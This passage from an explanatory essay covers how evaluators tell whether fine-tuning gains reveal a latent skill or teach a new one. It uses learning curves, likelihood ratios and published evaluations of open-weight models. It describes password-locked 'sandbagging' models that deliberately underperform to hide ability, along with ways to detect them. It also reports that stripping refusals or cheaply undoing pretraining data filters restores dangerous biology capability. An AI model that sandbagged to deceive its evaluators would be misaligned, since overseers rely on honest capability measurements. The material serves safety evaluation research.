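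That was half right. One demonstration always brought a sandbagging model called Cedar above the score it got with the password. But one of the models without a lock gained 10 points on a science test, and so did a weaker reference model on some reasoning tasks. Even with training allowed, the examiners classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to fine-tune the other sandbagging model, Oak, on the one test where it underperformed. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates. The models without a lock may also have had latent skills for ordinary reasons, in which case their gains were real elicitation and not false alarms.

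### Patterns and what to check next

Two models can have the same n90 and very different curves, and each shape has its own rival explanations.

| Pattern | Competing explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Early jump to a high plateau | Latent skill; format or answer cues; a skill with few parts; a memorised solution that fits every test question | Give the same examples to a model that lacks the skill, and test on questions that need a different solution |
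| Early jump to a low plateau | Format learning alone; latent skill with weak demonstrations or a poor layout; latent knowledge of part of the subject | Compare accuracy among usable replies, then try better demonstrations, a second layout or reinforcement learning |
| Steady gains | Teaching; latent skill with too few updates in small runs; answers that carry little information; an average of runs that either succeed or fail | Retune at each size, plot every run, and test on items that the training examples cannot teach |
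| Flat, then a late jump | Teaching a skill that needs all its parts; a latent behaviour that the model almost never produces; scoring without partial credit | Add updates at small sizes, give partial credit, and look for intermediate steps in the model's activity |
| Jump followed by steady gains | Format learning, then teaching; a latent part and a taught part; common items first and rare ones later | Run the format controls, then estimate the shares |

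Taylor and colleagues' tic-tac-toe test shows that an early jump to a high plateau can be weak evidence of an unlocked skill. Training on one winning game took most of their models to nearly 100%, including models with no lock. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves from that one game. Testing against a second opponent that played differently would have exposed this.

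Gains on untrained topics were a sign of the hidden skill in Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models, but in Taylor and colleagues' experiments this check gave both a false positive and a false negative. One coding demonstration raised the reference model's score on the reasoning tasks by 10 points, as much as training directly on those tasks did, although nobody had locked that model. Oak, which hid its ability on a single hacking test, didn't improve on that test after training on other tasks.

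When a curve is flat or low, the evaluator can also use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that such probes could extract misuse-relevant signals from models whose developers had filtered the pretraining data. Because a probe also learns from examples, the evaluator should fit the same probe to a model that lacks the skill for comparison.

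Likelihood ratios from several checks cannot simply be multiplied. Suppose that 14 of the 20 hidden-skill models and 4 of the 20 others also gain on untrained tasks, a ratio of 3.5. Multiplying this by the learning curve's ratio of 5.3 gives 18.7, which raises the probability of a hidden skill from 30% to 89%. But the models that learn quickly may be the same ones that gain on untrained tasks. If 13 hidden-skill models and 2 of the others show both results, the correct ratio is 6.5 and the probability is 74%. The problem is worse for n90 and excess description length, which often come from the same training runs.

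### Mixed verdicts

A single probability does not describe a model that had part of the skill before fine-tuning. Suppose we train model C on the same examples as a matched control that lacks the skill.

| Training examples | 0 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 20 | 38 | 46 | 51 | 56 | 61 |
| Control | 20 | 24 | 29 | 34 | 39 | 44 |

C jumps and then gains 5 points each time the data quadruples. Its curve alone does not determine how much of the gain was elicited. Counting all the gain up to 16 examples as elicited gives 26 of the 41 points, or 63%. Extending the later straight line back to one example, where it passes through 36, gives a jump of 16 points, or 39%.

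The control allows a firmer split of C's gain. It gained 24 points, none of them from a latent skill. If both models gain 6 points when trained on shuffled answers, C's 41-point gain splits into 6 points from format, 18 from teaching and 17 from elicitation, which makes the elicited share 41%. With 500 test questions and independent errors in the four scores used to calculate the 17 points, the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 25 points, or 22% to 61% of the gain.

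This subtraction assumes that C learned as much from the examples as the control did. Donoway and colleagues' experiments, which first taught models a related skill, suggest that a model that already has part of a skill may learn the rest faster, so some of the 17 points may come from teaching. It is therefore best to report the shares in points, with their interval and the control used to calculate them.

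Even a deliberately hidden skill can give a mixed result. On the hacking test, the password raised Oak's score by 13 points, but training Oak on one demonstration after the game raised it by about 35, according to Taylor and colleagues. The password lock therefore accounts for at most 37% of the gain. The remaining 22 points could reflect other latent ability, something in the demonstration itself, or luck, since the method keeps the epoch with the largest gain on the test.

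### What to disclose

A report should let someone else redo the calculation and disagree with one step of it. That requires:

- the training-set sizes, counted in distinct problems, with the length of the demonstrations and who or what wrote them
- the number of random draws and runs at each size, with every run's score as well as the mean
- the training recipe at each size, and which questions the evaluator used to choose it
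- every prompt tried, the best score from prompting alone, and the number of samples per question in any sampling check
- the scoring rule, including the token limit, partial credit and the share of replies in usable form
- the format controls, including any that went against the verdict
- the method used to find the ceiling, and the n90 under another plausible ceiling
- the reference curves, how each reference model came to have or lack the skill, and how many separate base models they represent
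- the starting probability, the likelihood ratio and the final probability, with intervals

For the invented model in the first example, the verdict might read: "The model's n90 was 40 examples. Among the reference models, 16 of 20 with a hidden skill and 3 of 20 without it learned as fast. The probability of a hidden skill rose from 30% to 70%, with a range of 44% to 87%." The range covers only the sampling error in the reference counts, so the verdict needs a separate sentence on any doubts about how well the reference models match the tested model.

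### Published evaluations in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have all described gains from fine-tuning, but none of the published evaluations below includes scores from separate fine-tunes at several data sizes, so readers cannot calculate an n90 from them.

The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, the company fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning and assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. They report scores before and after training, with 95% confidence intervals, and one curve of performance against training steps.

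Wallace and colleagues reach what amounts to a mixed verdict on their biology results. They attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to training with a web browser, but don't quantify each one's share. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model passed the expert baseline of roughly 20%. Measuring improvement from zero would credit the biology training with ability that the refusals had hidden. They also tested a version trained only to stop refusing, which is a better starting point for measuring the remaining improvement.

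In cybersecurity, training on 264 hacking challenges raised the score on professional-level ones only slightly, within the confidence intervals. Supervised fine-tuning and two ways of choosing among several attempts added no more than four points. Wallace and colleagues think the remaining failures came mostly from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools. They also list the small training sets as one reason they may have missed the model's true maximum. Also fine-tuning on subsets of 66 and 132 challenges would have shown whether the score was still rising with data.

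Thinking Machines Lab released its open model Inkling in July 2026. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes variants with refusals suppressed, "intended to estimate latent capability". *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), also from Thinking Machines Lab, adds that the company ran a fine-tuning study to bring out worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models, but it published no data sizes or scores for the variants. Suppressing refusals brings out what a model would otherwise decline to do, which may be less than it could do after training on good demonstrations.

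UK AISI varies budgets in its evaluations, but these are budgets for test-time compute. It reported in 2026 that raising the usual limits changes both the measured capability of AI agents and how fast the best systems appear to improve. Outside evaluators also have little basis for choosing a starting probability. UK AISI noted in 2025 that developers have not published the details of how they filter pretraining data or how well the filtering works, so evaluators cannot tell which subjects a model should be missing.

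The closest thing to a recovery curve is for a different kind of model, one that learns to predict protein sequences. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including several UK AISI researchers, removed viral proteins from the pretraining data. They then fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences and tested them at intervals until the models matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The unfiltered model provides a known ceiling, which most evaluations lack. But the scores come from checkpoints along one run, as they do in *No Second Run*.

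### When teaching is cheap

Maiwald and colleagues' filtered models had seen none of the removed proteins in pretraining, so the gain would count mostly as teaching. Yet fine-tuning restored the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences in only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU, at a cost of about $47 to $79. The researchers also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model.

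In both cases, a correct verdict of "taught" would be little evidence of safety, because the number of examples matters less to an attacker than how hard they are to get. Millions of tokens of public papers may be easier to obtain than 40 expert-written demonstrations that would unlock a latent skill.

Whether a skill was latent or taught also doesn't change the score a fine-tuned model reaches. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper limit on the scores particular models will achieve. If attackers can fine-tune the model, that limit has to include whatever they could teach it with few resources. An evaluator can report the probability that a skill was latent along with the fewest resources known to be enough to reach a dangerous score, broken down into data, computing and expertise. A skill that can be taught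 with $80 and a public dataset may deserve the same precautions as a latent one.
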